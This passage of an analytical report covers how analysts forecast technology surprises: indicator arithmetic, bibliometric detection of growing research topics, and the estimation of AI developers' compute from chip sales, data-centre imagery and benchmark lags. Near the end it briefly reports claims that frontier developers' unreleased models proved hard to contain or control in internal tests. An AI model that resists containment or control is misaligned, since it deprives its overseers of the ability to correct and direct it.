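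In the extreme case, the second sign is a copy of the first. The Defense Intelligence Agency's *A Tradecraft Primer* (2008) warns analysts about circular reporting, in which one claim reaches them through several channels and looks like confirmation. Five newspapers that repeat one anonymous source count as one sign, so the estimate should stay at 17 percent. The agency also tells analysts to judge a source and its information separately, because an excellent source may pass on fourth-hand information.

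The result also depends heavily on the prior. With the same two independent signs, a prior of 2 percent gives a probability of about 20 percent, and a prior of 10 percent gives 57 percent. Analysts rarely have good records for calculating any of these numbers, so they should report a range. The arithmetic is still useful because analysts have to state how strong they think each sign is, and colleagues can then challenge the numbers.

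### Screening 200 developers

An office that watches many companies has a further problem. Suppose, again for illustration, that it screens 200 developers, two of which matter, and that its method detects 90 percent of those that matter and wrongly flags 10 percent of the rest.

On average the office will flag 1.8 of the two important developers and 19.8 of the 198 others, or about 22 in all. Only about 8 percent of these flags will be right, although the method may sound 90 percent accurate. The unimportant companies are so numerous that even a small error rate among them produces most of the flags.

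Better detection would hardly help, because even if the office caught both important developers every time, about 9 percent of its flags would be right. Cutting the false-positive rate from 10 percent to 1 percent instead would raise that figure to 48 percent. So an office should usually spend its effort on ruling companies out.

One way to do that is to check the flagged companies again using different evidence. If the second check is as accurate as the first and its errors are independent, about 3.6 companies remain and 45 percent of them matter. But the chance of catching any one important developer falls from 90 to 81 percent. A first flag should therefore lead to a closer look, not a message to a minister. How likely a threat must be before anyone acts depends on the consequences of acting and of waiting.

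### How lists go wrong

Long lists produce false alarms even when each item is good. If an office watches 20 independent indicators for one company, and each has a 10 percent chance of appearing for an innocent reason, there is an 88 percent chance that at least one will do so. Long lists also exhaust the people who check them. Dewar and colleagues set no firm limit on the number of assumptions to carry forward, but say that 2,000 is "clearly too many". They would cut the list by risk, which is roughly an assumption's importance multiplied by its chance of failing, and would involve senior leaders in the cuts. They also want planners to name who will monitor each signpost, since the organisation best placed to do so is often not the planners' own.

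Indicators also go out of date. After DeepSeek, an office might watch for cheap, open-weight Chinese models and miss an expensive, closed American one such as Claude Mythos. Pherson Associates warn that old or narrow indicators can encourage analysts to discard new evidence and make the officials who rely on them complacent. The National Research Council committee similarly worried that too much rigour in its own method could create "a new set of blinders". The remedy is to test a list of indicators on cases that were not used to write it. Those cases should include companies that looked promising but failed, because a list that fits the famous surprises may fit hundreds of failures equally well.

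The target may also deceive the people watching it. Langan Riekhof and Lin call denial and deception the easiest way to achieve surprise, and give the example of Russia, which made its preparations to invade Ukraine in 2022 look like training exercises. Some targets hide a real capability, as the builders of China's lithography prototype did. Others bluff, as when a company exaggerates its progress to attract investors. When a target hides its work successfully, a missing sign should lower the estimate very little. If bluffing is common, seeing a sign should raise the estimate very little, because the sign appears almost as often when the hypothesis is false.

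Signs that are expensive or difficult to produce protect best against bluffing, so a test on unseen questions is better evidence than a press release. For hidden programmes, an analyst needs several kinds of evidence that the target would have to suppress separately. The Defense Intelligence Agency advises analysts to consider deception every time they evaluate a source or report, because they too often leave that question to a separate review. Keeping the list of indicators secret also helps, because targets that learn the indicators adapt to them, but the agency then cannot ask outside scientists to improve the list.

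Suspicion of deception can also mislead analysts, as it helped to do in the 2002 American estimate on Iraq. If an analyst treats finding a factory as evidence of a programme, and not finding one as evidence of a well-hidden programme, the search can't help the analyst judge whether the programme exists. Analysts can avoid this by writing down beforehand what the target could realistically hide, and which missing signs would lower the estimated likelihood of a programme.

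## Monitoring papers, patents and researchers

Scientific papers and patents are the largest open record of what laboratories are working on, and nearly all of them include names, employers and a date. Nobody can read them all. The publisher Elsevier's Scopus database holds nearly 2.9 million papers from 2018 alone. Offices that monitor science therefore use software to find growing subjects, and ask experts to read only about those.

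### From millions of documents to a short list

Monitoring starts with gathering documents, either everything in a database or everything that matches a search, and cleaning them up. Mistakes at this stage affect all the later analysis. *Sealed bets on emerging research topics* (Gracia, 2026) describes software that looked for British authors by searching their addresses for the letters "uk". It also picked up Duke, Fukuoka and Milwaukee, and 31.5 percent of the records it marked as British were not.

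The software then groups the documents into topics. It can group papers that cite each other, which traces how researchers build on earlier work, or papers that use similar words, which works even for documents nobody has cited yet. Grouping by words can mislead, however, because a new technology may not have its final name yet. In July 2011, all eight records on the hepatitis C drug sofosbuvir in PubMed, a medical database, used its code name, PSI-7977.

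Next, the software calculates how fast each topic is growing and how new it looks.

| Measure | How to calculate it | What a high value suggests |
|---|---|---|
| Publication share | The topic's papers divided by all papers that year | Many researchers work on it |
| Growth rate | Yearly change in the topic's papers or share | Interest is rising |
| Stage | 1 divided by (years since the topic's share peaked, plus 1) | The topic has not started to decline |
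| Paper vitality | Average of 1/(age + 1) for the topic's papers from the past ten years | Most of the work is new |
| Reference vitality | A similar average for the works those papers cite | Researchers are building on recent discoveries |
| Burst | A sudden switch from a low to a high rate of publication | Something has changed |
| Atypical combination | How rarely the journals a paper cites appear together, compared with chance | The authors have joined distant fields |
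| Patent citations | The number of patents that cite a paper or an earlier patent | Inventors are using the work |

Finally, specialists look at the topics with the highest scores, throw out the mistakes and explain what is left.

Growth has been a more useful signal than novelty so far. Gracia tested two novelty measures, atypical combinations and the disruption index, which is high when later papers cite a work but not its predecessors. Neither did better than chance at picking topics that were about to grow.

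### How late the evidence arrives

A researcher can post a preprint, a paper that has not yet been peer reviewed, within days of finishing it. Journal review adds months and sometimes more than a year. Patent offices generally publish an application 18 months after the inventor files it.

Patent citations accumulate slowly. Tsesmelis, Dolamic and colleagues (2022), in *Identifying Emerging Technologies and Leading Companies using Network Dynamics of Patent Clusters*, cite an estimate that the median citation of a patent comes four to five years after publication. An invention filed in January 2020 would become public in mid-2021 and would not have half its citations until about 2026. To avoid the wait, these Swiss defence researchers trained software on older US patents to predict which new ones would be heavily cited. This saves years, but it relies on predicted citations rather than evidence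 that others have used the invention.

Patents usually cite a paper later than other papers do, according to *Can Large Language Models Estimate the Likely Technological Impact of Scientific Research?* (2026), and research can influence a technology without any patent citing it. Official subject headings also lag. For five topics that Gracia dated, PubMed's managers created the heading between one and seven years after the topic began to rise.

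These delays matter more for AI than for jet engines, which take decades to develop. DeepSeek released R1 well under a year after its cheap V2 model, so a patent application filed on the day V2 came out could still have been secret when R1 appeared.

### Predicting which research topics will grow

The Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity (IARPA), which funds research for US intelligence agencies, ran a programme called FUSE from 2011 to 2017. It was meant to scan papers and patents in English and Chinese and flag emerging fields two to five years ahead. Dewey Murdick, the programme's founding manager, found that the main difficulty was deciding what would count as success. After consulting potential users, the team settled on a rule of thumb that a list of terms would be minimally useful if a third of them became prominent and if it included half of all the terms that did.

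Precision is the share of flags that turn out right, and recall is the share of real cases that the method catches. The critical success index, which weather forecasters use for rare events, combines the two by dividing hits by the sum of hits, false alarms and misses. If 100 topics take off and a list of 150 contains 50 of them, the index is 50/(50 + 100 + 50), or 25 percent. The FUSE threshold was also 25 percent, which is slightly higher than three-day forecasts of extreme weather usually reach.

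Murdick and two specialists in mapping science later tried to clear it on a much larger scale. Klavans, Boyack and Murdick (2020), in *A Novel Approach to Predicting Exceptional Growth in Research*, used citations to sort tens of millions of Scopus papers into about 100,000 research communities. They defined exceptional growth as a rise of more than 8 percent a year in a community's share of all publications. They looked three years ahead and measured from the community's previous peak, so that a mere recovery from a slump would not count. Their score for each community was:

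0.292 × stage + 0.473 × paper vitality + 0.100 × change in reference vitality + 0.113 × papers in leading journals

The method first puts each measure on a common scale. The main test used data up to 2014 to forecast outcomes in 2017. In computing, 172 of 3,261 communities grew exceptionally, or about 5 percent. The method flagged 258 communities, of which 43 percent grew exceptionally, and caught 65 percent of the real cases. Its critical success index was therefore about 35 percent. Of the ten computing topics with the highest scores, eight grew exceptionally, including the internet of things. Forecasts in six of nine broad fields met the FUSE standard. The method did worst in a group that included law, politics and economics, where only a fifth of its flags were correct.

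This is the best large test of its kind, but it makes the method look more accurate than it is. The results exclude communities with fewer than 20 papers in the forecast year. When Klavans and colleagues included them, the index fell below 25 percent in every year. This matters for early warning because a technology that nobody is watching yet is likely to be in a small community. They also set the number of flags at one and a half times the number of communities that actually grew, which a forecaster could not know in advance. They had chosen the weights in the formula using forecasts from 2013 and 2014, so the 2014 test was not blind. A formula with only four weights cannot be fitted to each of tens of thousands of outcomes, but a later year would have been a fairer test.

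They published a list of ten AI topics they expected to grow exceptionally after 2018, and promised to score the forecasts once they had data through 2021. In 2026, Gracia looked for the scores and did not find them.

### Weak signals in hypersonics and underwater sensing

Canadian government researchers have looked for weak signals, by which they mean terms or topics that are still rare but spreading quickly. For *Detecting Emerging Technologies and their Evolution*, Ebadi, Auger and Gauthier (2022) collected 21,590 Scopus records from 1985 to 2020 on hypersonics, or flight at more than five times the speed of sound. A language model extracted keywords from each three-year interval. The team then compared how often each keyword appeared, how many papers it appeared in, and how quickly both numbers grew. Specialists checked and classified the 442 resulting signals.

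The team tested its method by checking whether weak signals from 1985–1996 or 1997–2008 became strong, meaning both common and fast-growing, in a later period. Some did, including "aeroshell" (the heat shield around a spacecraft) and "magnetohydrodynamics", which engineers use to improve hypersonic engines, but so did "ice", "cloud" and "echo". The team did not report what share of weak signals became strong, so readers cannot compare the method with chance. It also set the threshold for fast growth at the median, so half of the keywords would count as fast-growing even in a period when nothing important happened.

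The most serious miss was "glider", which the method did not pick up until 2009–2020, when it was already a strong signal. Boost-glide missiles had been in development since the early 2000s. Ebadi and colleagues suggest that the method may have missed the term because they relied on one database, or because the subject was split between words such as "boost" and "glide".

Two years later, the same researchers tracked topics instead of keywords. In *WISDOM*, Ebadi, Auger and Gauthier (2024) sorted 9,046 papers on underwater sensing from 2004 to 2021 into 73 topics and followed them over three six-year periods. Eighteen topics were weak signals at some point, and none later became a strong signal. Fifteen of them had time to develop, while the other three appeared as weak signals only in the last period. The eighteen also included "Canadian Navy" and "China's Military Modernization", which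 are not technologies.

These results show that a sensible-looking list is weak evidence that a method works, because a specialist can usually find a reason why a topic like underwater fish tracking might matter. The method may still be useful, since underwater sensing may have had few breakthroughs to find.

### Newer tests in AI and medicine

Khanbayov and Kurban (2026), in *Topical Phase Transitions in Artificial Intelligence Research*, studied 80,814 papers from five leading AI conferences. They flagged a topic as of 2022 if it was recent, had grown at least 2.5-fold in a year, had appeared at three or more of the conferences and was still fairly small. They counted a flag as correct if the number of papers per year on the topic at least tripled at some point in 2023–2025.

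Of 223 topics, 30 tripled. The method flagged 71 topics, including 19 of the 30 that tripled, for a precision of 27 percent and a recall of 63 percent. A random choice would have been right 13.5 percent of the time. The critical success index was about 23 percent, just below the old FUSE threshold. The method missed interpretability, the study of how AI models work internally, because the term was too old to count as recent.

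Even this modest score should be discounted somewhat. Khanbayov and Kurban set their thresholds using data up to 2021, but they took the idea for the criteria from five known successes, one of which did not emerge until 2024. They also counted papers on each topic instead of measuring the topic's share of all accepted papers. The conferences accepted 2.3 times as many papers in 2025 as in 2022, so the number of papers on a topic could triple while its share rose by only about a third.

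The method's signals can also come late. The number of papers on language models at these conferences stayed below 340 a year through 2022, then rose to 944 in 2023 and 3,720 in 2025. OpenAI had released ChatGPT in November 2022, so the surge came after the public already knew about language models. Similarly, the method's strongest signal for 2026–2028 is "reasoning", based on papers from 2025, but DeepSeek had released its reasoning model R1 at the start of that year.

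Gracia used standard methods to pick topics from PubMed. Each method picked 20 topics a year from 2017 to 2022, for a total of 120 per method. A topic counted as a success if its yearly number of papers tripled within about three years and reached 100, and as a failure if that number fell by at least 30 percent.

| Way of choosing 120 topics | Successes | Failures |
|---|---|---|
| At random | 1.8 | 10.3 |
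| Most papers in the previous year | 0 | 5 |
| Fastest recent growth | 22 | 47 |
| Burst detection | 45 | 10 |

Choosing the fastest growers found many successes but twice as many failures, presumably because some fads were already ending. Burst detection was right more than a third of the time, which is far better than chance and good enough for choosing what an expert should read next.

Gracia's own detector scored 85 successes and 3 failures, but Gracia developed it knowing the outcomes, and the French company Loxyn keeps its design secret. Six lists of forecasts, sealed so nobody can alter them, come due in 2029 and 2030 and will be a much better test. Gracia also surveyed public sources and found no commercial provider or government programme that publishes assessments of its own past lists. An agency considering such a service should ask for the provider's lists from five years ago.

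Growth in the literature on a technology is also weak evidence that the technology will work. Among 125 experimental drug molecules, the strength of the early publication signal was no better than chance at distinguishing those that survived from those that failed.

Patents may give earlier signs. Fenoaltea, Santoro and colleagues (2026), in *Anticipating Innovation Using Large Language Models*, trained a language model on patents and report that new combinations of technologies leave traces in patent language "even decades in advance". Such traces could help someone who funds research, but a warning officer would also need to know in which decade the combination will appear.

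### Did the ASPI tracker foresee DeepSeek?

The Australian Strategic Policy Institute (ASPI), a think tank, uses research papers to compare countries. Its Critical Technology Tracker takes journal and conference papers from the Web of Science database and keeps the most cited 10 percent from each year. As ASPI's *Methodology* explains, a paper's authors share the credit equally, and each author's share is split equally among their institutions. If one author of a five-author paper has two employers, each employer gets a tenth of the credit for that author's work on the paper. The tracker ranks countries and institutions by their totals over five years.

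Days after American technology shares fell in January 2025, *Could’ve seen it coming*, an article on ASPI's commentary site The Strategist, argued that the tracker had made DeepSeek's advance foreseeable. Chinese institutions had produced 36.5 percent of the most cited machine-learning papers from 2019 to 2023, against 15.4 percent for American ones. Tsinghua University, where several of DeepSeek's key researchers had studied, ranked second in the world.

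The article does not point to any earlier ASPI statement that named DeepSeek, described a cheap model or gave a date. The tracker could hardly have done so, because its data stopped at the end of 2023, the year DeepSeek was founded, and it takes time for a new company's papers to be cited. In natural language processing, the field closest to DeepSeek's product, the United States still narrowly led, with 24.8 percent to China's 24.1. China took the lead there only in the data for 2021–2025, which The Strategist's *ASPI’s Critical Technology Tracker* reported on 31 March 2026, fourteen months after R1's release.

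The tracker also did not single out AI. By August 2024 it showed China leading in 57 of 64 technologies, so the same reasoning would have made a Chinese surprise foreseeable in almost every field. In advanced aircraft engines, for example, China produced about 75 percent of the most cited research in 2025, according to ASPI's *Research*. An outside expert quoted in e-mc2.gr's *China leads research in 90% of crucial technologies* used these engines to show that highly cited papers do not necessarily lead to engineering skill or commercial success.

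ASPI did identify national strength, which was useful. An official who believed that China lacked the talent to build a leading AI model should have changed their mind on seeing the data. But the data would only have raised their estimate of the odds that some Chinese laboratory would catch up at some point. That is a reason to start looking at laboratories, but it doesn't warn of a breakthrough at any particular one. ASPI's *Our Reports* had been more careful in 2024, when it said the tracker's purpose was "not to assess the current state of play".

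Iran's drones may be a better example for ASPI. Iran ranked fourth for drone research in 2011–2015, years before Russia began using Iranian drones against Ukraine in 2022. However, ASPI first published that ranking in 2024. The tracker's updates are still slow for early warning, with papers from 2026 due to be added in June 2027.

### Language models as readers and writers

Most of these methods use mainly English-language text. Ebadi and colleagues left out papers in other languages when they built WISDOM. Klavans and colleagues noticed that Scopus had about as many Chinese AI papers as American ones, but that the Chinese papers had far fewer citations. They wondered whether the database was missing the Chinese-language literature that would have cited them.

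Language models can translate and summarise that literature much faster than linguists can. They are most useful with narrow questions, such as who did the work, what they measured and what equipment they used. The model should return the original passage with each answer so that someone who reads the language can check the answer. That person should also check a random sample of the documents the model rejected, to see whether it missed anything relevant.

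It is harder to test whether a language model can judge which research will matter. If an analyst asks about a paper from 2018, the model's training data may already include what happened next. Gracia found a similar problem in a detector that used no language model. It had judged topics from 2021 using data that reflected the later decline in COVID-19 papers, and its results fell sharply when that information was removed. A fair test therefore uses papers published after the model was trained. *PreScience* (2026), a set of forecasting tests, includes a broadly similar task, in which a model must predict how each topic's share of papers will change from one period to a later one.

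AI also writes papers, which makes counting them less informative. In October 2026 the preprint server arXiv capped the number of papers each person could submit, after a flood of AI-assisted work. A jump in papers on a topic used to mean that more people were spending months on it, but now it may only mean that such papers are easy to generate. The cap could also make a topic appear to shrink when interest in it has not changed. Measuring each topic's share of all papers corrects for the flood only if it inflates every topic in the same proportion. Counting independent teams that obtained the same result is safer, since a second laboratory still has to do the experiment.

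### When laboratories stop publishing

Companies were the leading publishers in four of the ten AI topics that Klavans and colleagues picked in 2018, and Alphabet, Google's parent company, led in three. If firms like these keep their results secret, a topic can seem to fade while work on it speeds up.

A sudden stop in publication can be a sign that research has become secret. In 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flerov noticed that American journals had stopped carrying papers on nuclear fission. He concluded that the work had become secret and wrote to Stalin. His inference was sound because well-known scientists had been publishing on fission until shortly before and were unlikely to have all lost interest at once.

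When a company stops publishing on a subject, the reason is harder to infer. It may be protecting a product, the project may have failed, or the researchers may have left. An analyst can narrow this down by checking whether the people who used to publish still work there and still write about other subjects. If the whole team is still there and has stopped publishing on only one subject, the analyst has reason to look more closely.

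Governments can also restrict access to publications. In 2023 CNKI, the main Chinese academic database, suspended foreign subscribers' access to some of its collections, including dissertations. After such a change, an analyst may find fewer Chinese documents only because some are no longer accessible. Monitoring offices should therefore keep dated copies of what they collect and note every change of access. They should do this even for open databases, because their managers revise old entries. Gracia found that updates to PubMed's 2026 annual release had replaced about 1.3 million of its 40 million records by early October.

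### Following researchers without suspecting a nationality

Analysts can use the names on papers to follow people as well as topics. ASPI's Talent Tracker uses ORCID, a free register that gives each researcher a unique number, to show where people who write highly cited papers earned their degrees and where they work now. ASPI acknowledges that many researchers either never register or leave their records incomplete. People who work on secret projects are presumably among the least likely to keep their records up to date.

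When researchers change employers, the move can reveal a programme before its results do. The lithography patents from a former ASML manager's team in China were one such clue, though other recruits to the project worked under false names. An analyst who tracked Chinese scientists returning from America would have missed DeepSeek, whose founder said that the core team was "all local", with nobody who had trained or worked extensively abroad.

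Tracking researchers can also turn into suspecting them because of where they come from. Many scientists study in one country and work in another, almost all for ordinary reasons. If an office treats a Chinese degree or surname as a warning sign, nearly everyone it flags will be innocent. In 2022 the US Justice Department ended its China Initiative, a campaign against economic espionage, and acknowledged that the name had helped create a perception that the department viewed people with family or ethnic ties to China differently.

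This kind of suspicion also makes monitoring worse. Scientists who fear it may leave the country, stop filling in public records or refuse to talk to the analysts who need their help. An office can avoid much of the harm by counting researchers' moves by subject and employer, and investigating individuals only when it has specific evidence about their conduct. For instance, it can base an indicator on the experience of an AI developer's recruits without asking where they were born.

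## Monitoring AI developers through chips, data centres and model tests

A developer that stops publishing papers still needs chips, a data centre and a lot of electricity. Chip sellers report their revenue to investors, local governments publish permits, and commercial satellites photograph the sites. Once the developer releases a model, outsiders can test it.

A warning officer wants to know how good a model a particular developer can build, and when. Estimating this from chip sales and photographs requires a series of inferences, each with its own error.

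### Counting chips from company accounts

The research group Epoch AI estimates chip sales mostly from sellers' accounts. For Nvidia, it takes the revenue from data-centre computing hardware, divides it among chip models using executives' remarks to investors, and then divides each model's share by an estimated price. Nvidia's chief executive has said that the company sold 4 million Hopper-generation chips for $100 billion, which implies an average price of $25,000.

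The method works fairly well for Nvidia. It produced an estimate of 2.54 million chips of the newer Blackwell generation through October 2025, about 15 percent below the 3 million that Nvidia disclosed. Other sellers disclose less. In Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales*, the upper bound of a typical 90 percent confidence interval is about twice the lower bound. Epoch is least confident about its estimates for Amazon's chips, and for Huawei's it combines estimates from outside analysts.

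Sales figures do not show who uses the chips or whether they have been installed yet. Epoch AI uses analysts' figures and the largest buyers' capital spending to estimate how many Nvidia chips each has bought, but many buyers rent their chips out. OpenAI and Anthropic rent from companies such as Oracle and Amazon, often on secret terms. According to Epoch AI's *AI scaling*, OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI together used only 20 to 30 percent of the world's AI computing power in 2025.

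Outsiders know even less about how much computing power China rents. According to *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?*, researchers have a reasonable idea of how much China makes and buys, but not how much its companies rent from cloud providers. The article reports no known case of a provider giving this figure to the public or the US government. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* argues for making providers identify their customers, as banks must. Until they do, a Chinese developer could train a model on rented chips in another country, and analysts studying photographs of Inner Mongolia would not see it.

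Developers rarely disclose which chips they use. Hugging Face's *AI Hardware Choices are Highly Variable and Sparsely Disclosed* examined the 4,000 most downloaded models on the company's platform. Zhipu was the only notable laboratory to document training on Huawei's chips, although the press has widely reported that DeepSeek uses them too.

### Measuring a data centre from above

AI chips give off so much heat that most modern AI data centres have cooling equipment on the roof or beside the building. Analysts at Epoch AI look for this equipment, along with rows of backup generators and an electrical substation. They count the cooling units and their fans, then use manufacturers' specifications to estimate how much heat the site can remove. Nearly all the electricity a computer uses becomes heat, so they can also estimate how much power is available to the computers.

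At a Google building in Omaha, seven cooling towers with two 5.5-metre fans each implied 210.5 megawatts of cooling, almost exactly the capacity stated in a permit. At Microsoft's Fairwater site in Wisconsin, Epoch's analysts mistook air-cooled condensers for cooling towers and got 1.5 gigawatts, which was unrealistic for a building of that size. Epoch's analysis suggests that its power estimates are within a factor of 1.4 of the true value 80 percent of the time.

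Power records can reveal a site's planned size before there is much to photograph. Air-quality permits list diesel generators and gas turbines, and grid operators announce large new customers. But companies change their plans, and some install much less backup power than the site uses at its peak, so it helps to have several sources. Epoch had six for OpenAI and Oracle's site in Abilene, Texas. They put the power of each building between 139 and 190 MW, and Epoch settled on 147 MW.

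*What Huawei’s Horinger data center reveals about China’s compute gap* (Cottier and Bye, 2026) applies Epoch's method to a Huawei campus in Inner Mongolia. It expresses computing power in H100 equivalents, the number of Nvidia H100 chips that would match it.

| Step | Estimate for Horinger | Possible error |
|---|---|---|
| Count the cooling units | 286 MW for computers in four buildings | The analyst may misjudge the type of unit or how hard it runs |
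| Check which buildings are running | Three of the four | Water vapour and turning fans show activity, but not how much |
| Infer the chips from Huawei's sales at the time | About 105,000 Ascend 910C and 8,000 Ascend 910B chips | Huawei may have installed other chips or left racks empty |
| Convert to H100 equivalents | 81,000, with a 90 percent interval of 36,000 to 141,000 | Chips may perform worse than their specifications |
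| Identify the users | Probably many different ones | Rental contracts are private |

The upper end of the final range for Horinger's computing power is nearly four times the lower end, largely because outsiders could not see the chips. The estimate still shows that Horinger is far smaller than Colossus 2, SpaceX's site in Tennessee, which has about 14 times as much computing power.

It is harder to know what the analysts have missed. Epoch estimated on 3 December 2026 that its database covered 46 percent of the world's AI computing capacity, with a 90 percent interval of 30 to 79 percent. The database is more likely to omit sites below 100 megawatts, and some Amazon buildings have no obvious cooling equipment outside. Estimates for China are particularly uncertain. In *The Chinese AI Infrastructure Boom*, Everlyn, Patel and Schaabi (2026) found that published estimates of the country's total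 data-centre capacity differed by a factor of 15. The more than 1,000 facilities they counted had a combined capacity of over 24 gigawatts, but that includes ordinary computing as well as AI.

### Why computing power has become a weaker sign

Horinger may be small next to Colossus 2, but it may still be large enough to train an advanced model. If the whole campus worked on one model at 40 percent of its rated speed, it would perform 10^26 operations in about 18 days, or between 10 and 41 days across the interval in the table. Two state AI laws, California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act, use 10^26 training operations as the threshold for a frontier model, according to *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), a report from the Chinese technology site 机器之心.

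On 4 December 2026 Anthropic disclosed that most of the Claude models it had released that year took fewer than 10^26 operations to train, including some that advanced the frontier. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder, said that outsiders generally overestimated the company's training compute (IT之家, *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs*, 2026). Jared Kaplan, the chief science officer, attributed most of the recent growth in capability to better algorithms.

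Anthropic did not give a figure for each model, and "most" allows exceptions. In a reply to backslashN (2026), in *backslashN's Shortform*, Vladimir Nesov noted that the largest models, Mythos and Fable, could still have used more. After the disclosure, Nesov lowered an earlier guess of the computing power Anthropic used to train its Opus 4 models from about 50,000 H100s' worth to about 25,000.

An algorithmic improvement lets a developer reach the same result with fewer operations. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) puts models and tests on a single scale to compare old and new models that were never run on the same tests. It estimates that efficiency rises about sixfold a year. At that rate, a result that needs 10^26 operations today would need 10^26 ÷ 6^t after t years.

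The table shows how much equipment this would take. It assumes a 60-day training run on H100s at 40 percent of their rated speed, with each chip drawing 1.4 kilowatts, including cooling and other overheads.

| | Operations needed | H100 chips | Power |
|---|---|---|---|
| Today | 10^26 | 24,000 | 34 MW |
| After one year | 1.7 × 10^25 | 4,100 | 6 MW |
| After two years | 2.8 × 10^24 | 680 | 1 MW |

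A satellite analyst has some chance of finding a 34 MW site but almost none of spotting a 1 MW operation inside an ordinary data centre. Monitoring computing power may therefore warn of the first developer to reach a capability but miss many later ones.

The sixfold rate is uncertain. *Catch-up algorithmic progress might actually be 60× per year* suggests a much higher rate, though one participant in the discussion thought 60 was too high and 3 too low. After two years, a threefold rate would reduce the operations needed to 1.1 × 10^25, while a sixtyfold rate would reduce them to 2.8 × 10^22, 400 times fewer. The savings may also be smaller for smaller training runs. *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* (Davidson, 2026) explains that many techniques help little at small scales and much more at large ones. If so, the last row of the table is probably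 too low.

Developers are also doing more of their work outside the main training run. Epoch AI's *Three issues undermining compute-based AI policies* notes that pretraining, in which a model learns from a large body of text, accounted for 90 to 99 percent of training compute when the European Union drafted its AI Act. Developers now also use distillation, AI-generated training data and reinforcement learning, which regulators often leave out when they count training compute.

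Computing power still matters. Kaplan called it perhaps the most important resource for AI research, because developers need it to run experiments, generate data and do reinforcement learning, and they need more to serve customers. A large new data centre should still raise an analyst's estimate of what its users can do, but the lack of one should lower the estimate much less than it would have a few years ago.

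### Testing released models

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the US Commerce Department's National Institute of Standards and Technology, tests Chinese models. Its testers give a Chinese model and several American ones the same tasks, find the American model with the most similar results, and count the months between the two release dates.

CAISI's findings on DeepSeek changed quickly. Its first evaluation, in 2025, found the company's models behind American ones in performance, cost and security. CAISI (2026) evaluated the newer DeepSeek V4 Pro in April. Digital Watch's *DeepSeek V4 trails US frontier by eight months, according to CAISI evaluation* reports that V4 was still about eight months behind the American frontier in capability, but was more cost-efficient on five of seven benchmarks than GPT-5.4 mini, the most cost-competitive American model in the comparison.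 Depending on the task, V4 cost between 53 percent less and 41 percent more.

DeepSeek was no longer the obvious Chinese leader by then. CAISI had judged Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking the most capable Chinese model when it came out in November 2025. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) found that GLM-5.2, from the company formerly called Zhipu, was probably the best open-weight model in the world at its release on 16 June. Its overall ability was similar to that of GPT-5.2, released six months earlier, and its hacking ability to that of Claude Opus 4.6, released four months earlier.

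A four-month lag can be significant, as Anthropic announced the much stronger Claude Mythos during those months. CAISI and Britain's AI Security Institute jointly tested Moonshot's Kimi K3 on ExploitBench, a Carnegie Mellon University test of turning software flaws into working attacks. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* reports that K3 beat GLM-5.2 but could not manage the hardest levels. K3 also did not refuse to help with attacks, so its lower ability was the main limit on what a user could do with it.

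Most independent estimates of the lag are shorter than CAISI's eight months for DeepSeek V4. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) put open models about 4.4 months behind closed ones, using data from METR, a non-profit that measures the length of tasks a model can complete by the time a person would need for them. The task length for closed models doubled every 5.5 months, so a 4.4-month lag means they could handle tasks about 1.74 times as long (2^(4.4/5.5)).

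*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) counts the days between the public release of an open model's weights and the release of the first publicly available closed model that scored at least as well. The scores come from an index compiled by the testing company Artificial Analysis. By this measure, DeepSeek's R1 was 130 days behind in January 2025.

| Estimate | Model | Lag |
|---|---|---|
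| Digital Watch, reporting CAISI | DeepSeek V4 Pro | About 8 months |
| CAISI | GLM-5.2 | About 6 months overall, 4 for hacking |
| Mozilla | Leading open models | About 4.4 months |
| Raschka | Kimi K3 | 95 days at release |
| Raschka | Kimi K3.1 Pro | 64 days at release on 4 November 2026; 93 days by 3 December |

These estimates conflict less than they seem to, because most of them concern different models. The eight-month estimate is for DeepSeek, and anyone who took it as China's overall lag would have been badly surprised by Kimi K3.1 Pro. The lag also depends on the date of the estimate. In November, Kimi K3.1 Pro's lag grew by a day every day because Moonshot had not released anything better. An official who asks how far behind China is should get a range of about two to six months for its best recent models, stated with the date and the type of task.

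CAISI may be biased because its parent department promotes American technology. But anyone can download the weights and repeat the comparison, which is a better safeguard than most intelligence estimates have.

### How test scores mislead

A Chinese model can look stronger than it is if its training data included the test questions. Old tests have a similar effect, because they can't distinguish between models that all score near the maximum. In *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) argue that every benchmark belongs to a particular era, so measuring all models with one fixed set is a mistake. They add that nobody used R1 for economically valuable work in early 2025, despite the alarm it caused. That is surely an exaggeration, but test scores and practical value can differ.

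Distillation makes the scores harder to interpret, because a distilled model can do well on common tasks without gaining the original's ability on rare, difficult ones. The Decoder suggests this may explain Kimi K3's weak hacking results. If so, a general benchmark would overstate how close K3 is to the frontier. It would also overstate how well Moonshot could do if American companies stopped others from copying their models' outputs.

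Tests can just as easily make a developer look less capable than it is. Testers who give a model poor tools or too little time to reason will underestimate it, and the developer may have a better model that it has not released. A company chooses what to publish and when, so a long lag may only mean that its next release is a month away.

The lag may also be the wrong thing to measure. Chan (2026), a China specialist at the Brookings Institution, told a House committee that Chinese policymakers care more about using AI as a tool than about reaching artificial general intelligence. CAISI found in its first DeepSeek evaluation that the company was contributing to a rapid rise in the worldwide use of Chinese models. A cheap model that is six months behind could spread through factories and foreign governments while its test scores reassured American officials.

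### Models kept inside the company

Released models are only some of the models developers have, and not the latest. Axios reported in *Anthropic, OpenAI employees fear models are too unsafe to release* (2026) that Anthropic and OpenAI both had much more powerful models than their public ones, and had found them hard to contain or control in internal tests. It also reported that some employees were debating whether to keep future frontier models for internal use only.

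Ten days later, Anthropic published its own data in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026), a response to OpenAI's chief scientist, who had released similar data in November. 机器之心 reports the scores of three unreleased Anthropic models on the company's version of a combined capability index: 175.8 in August, 181.8 in September and 186.3 in November. Fable 5.2, the best Claude model available to the public in early December, scored 179.4, so Anthropic already had a stronger model in September.

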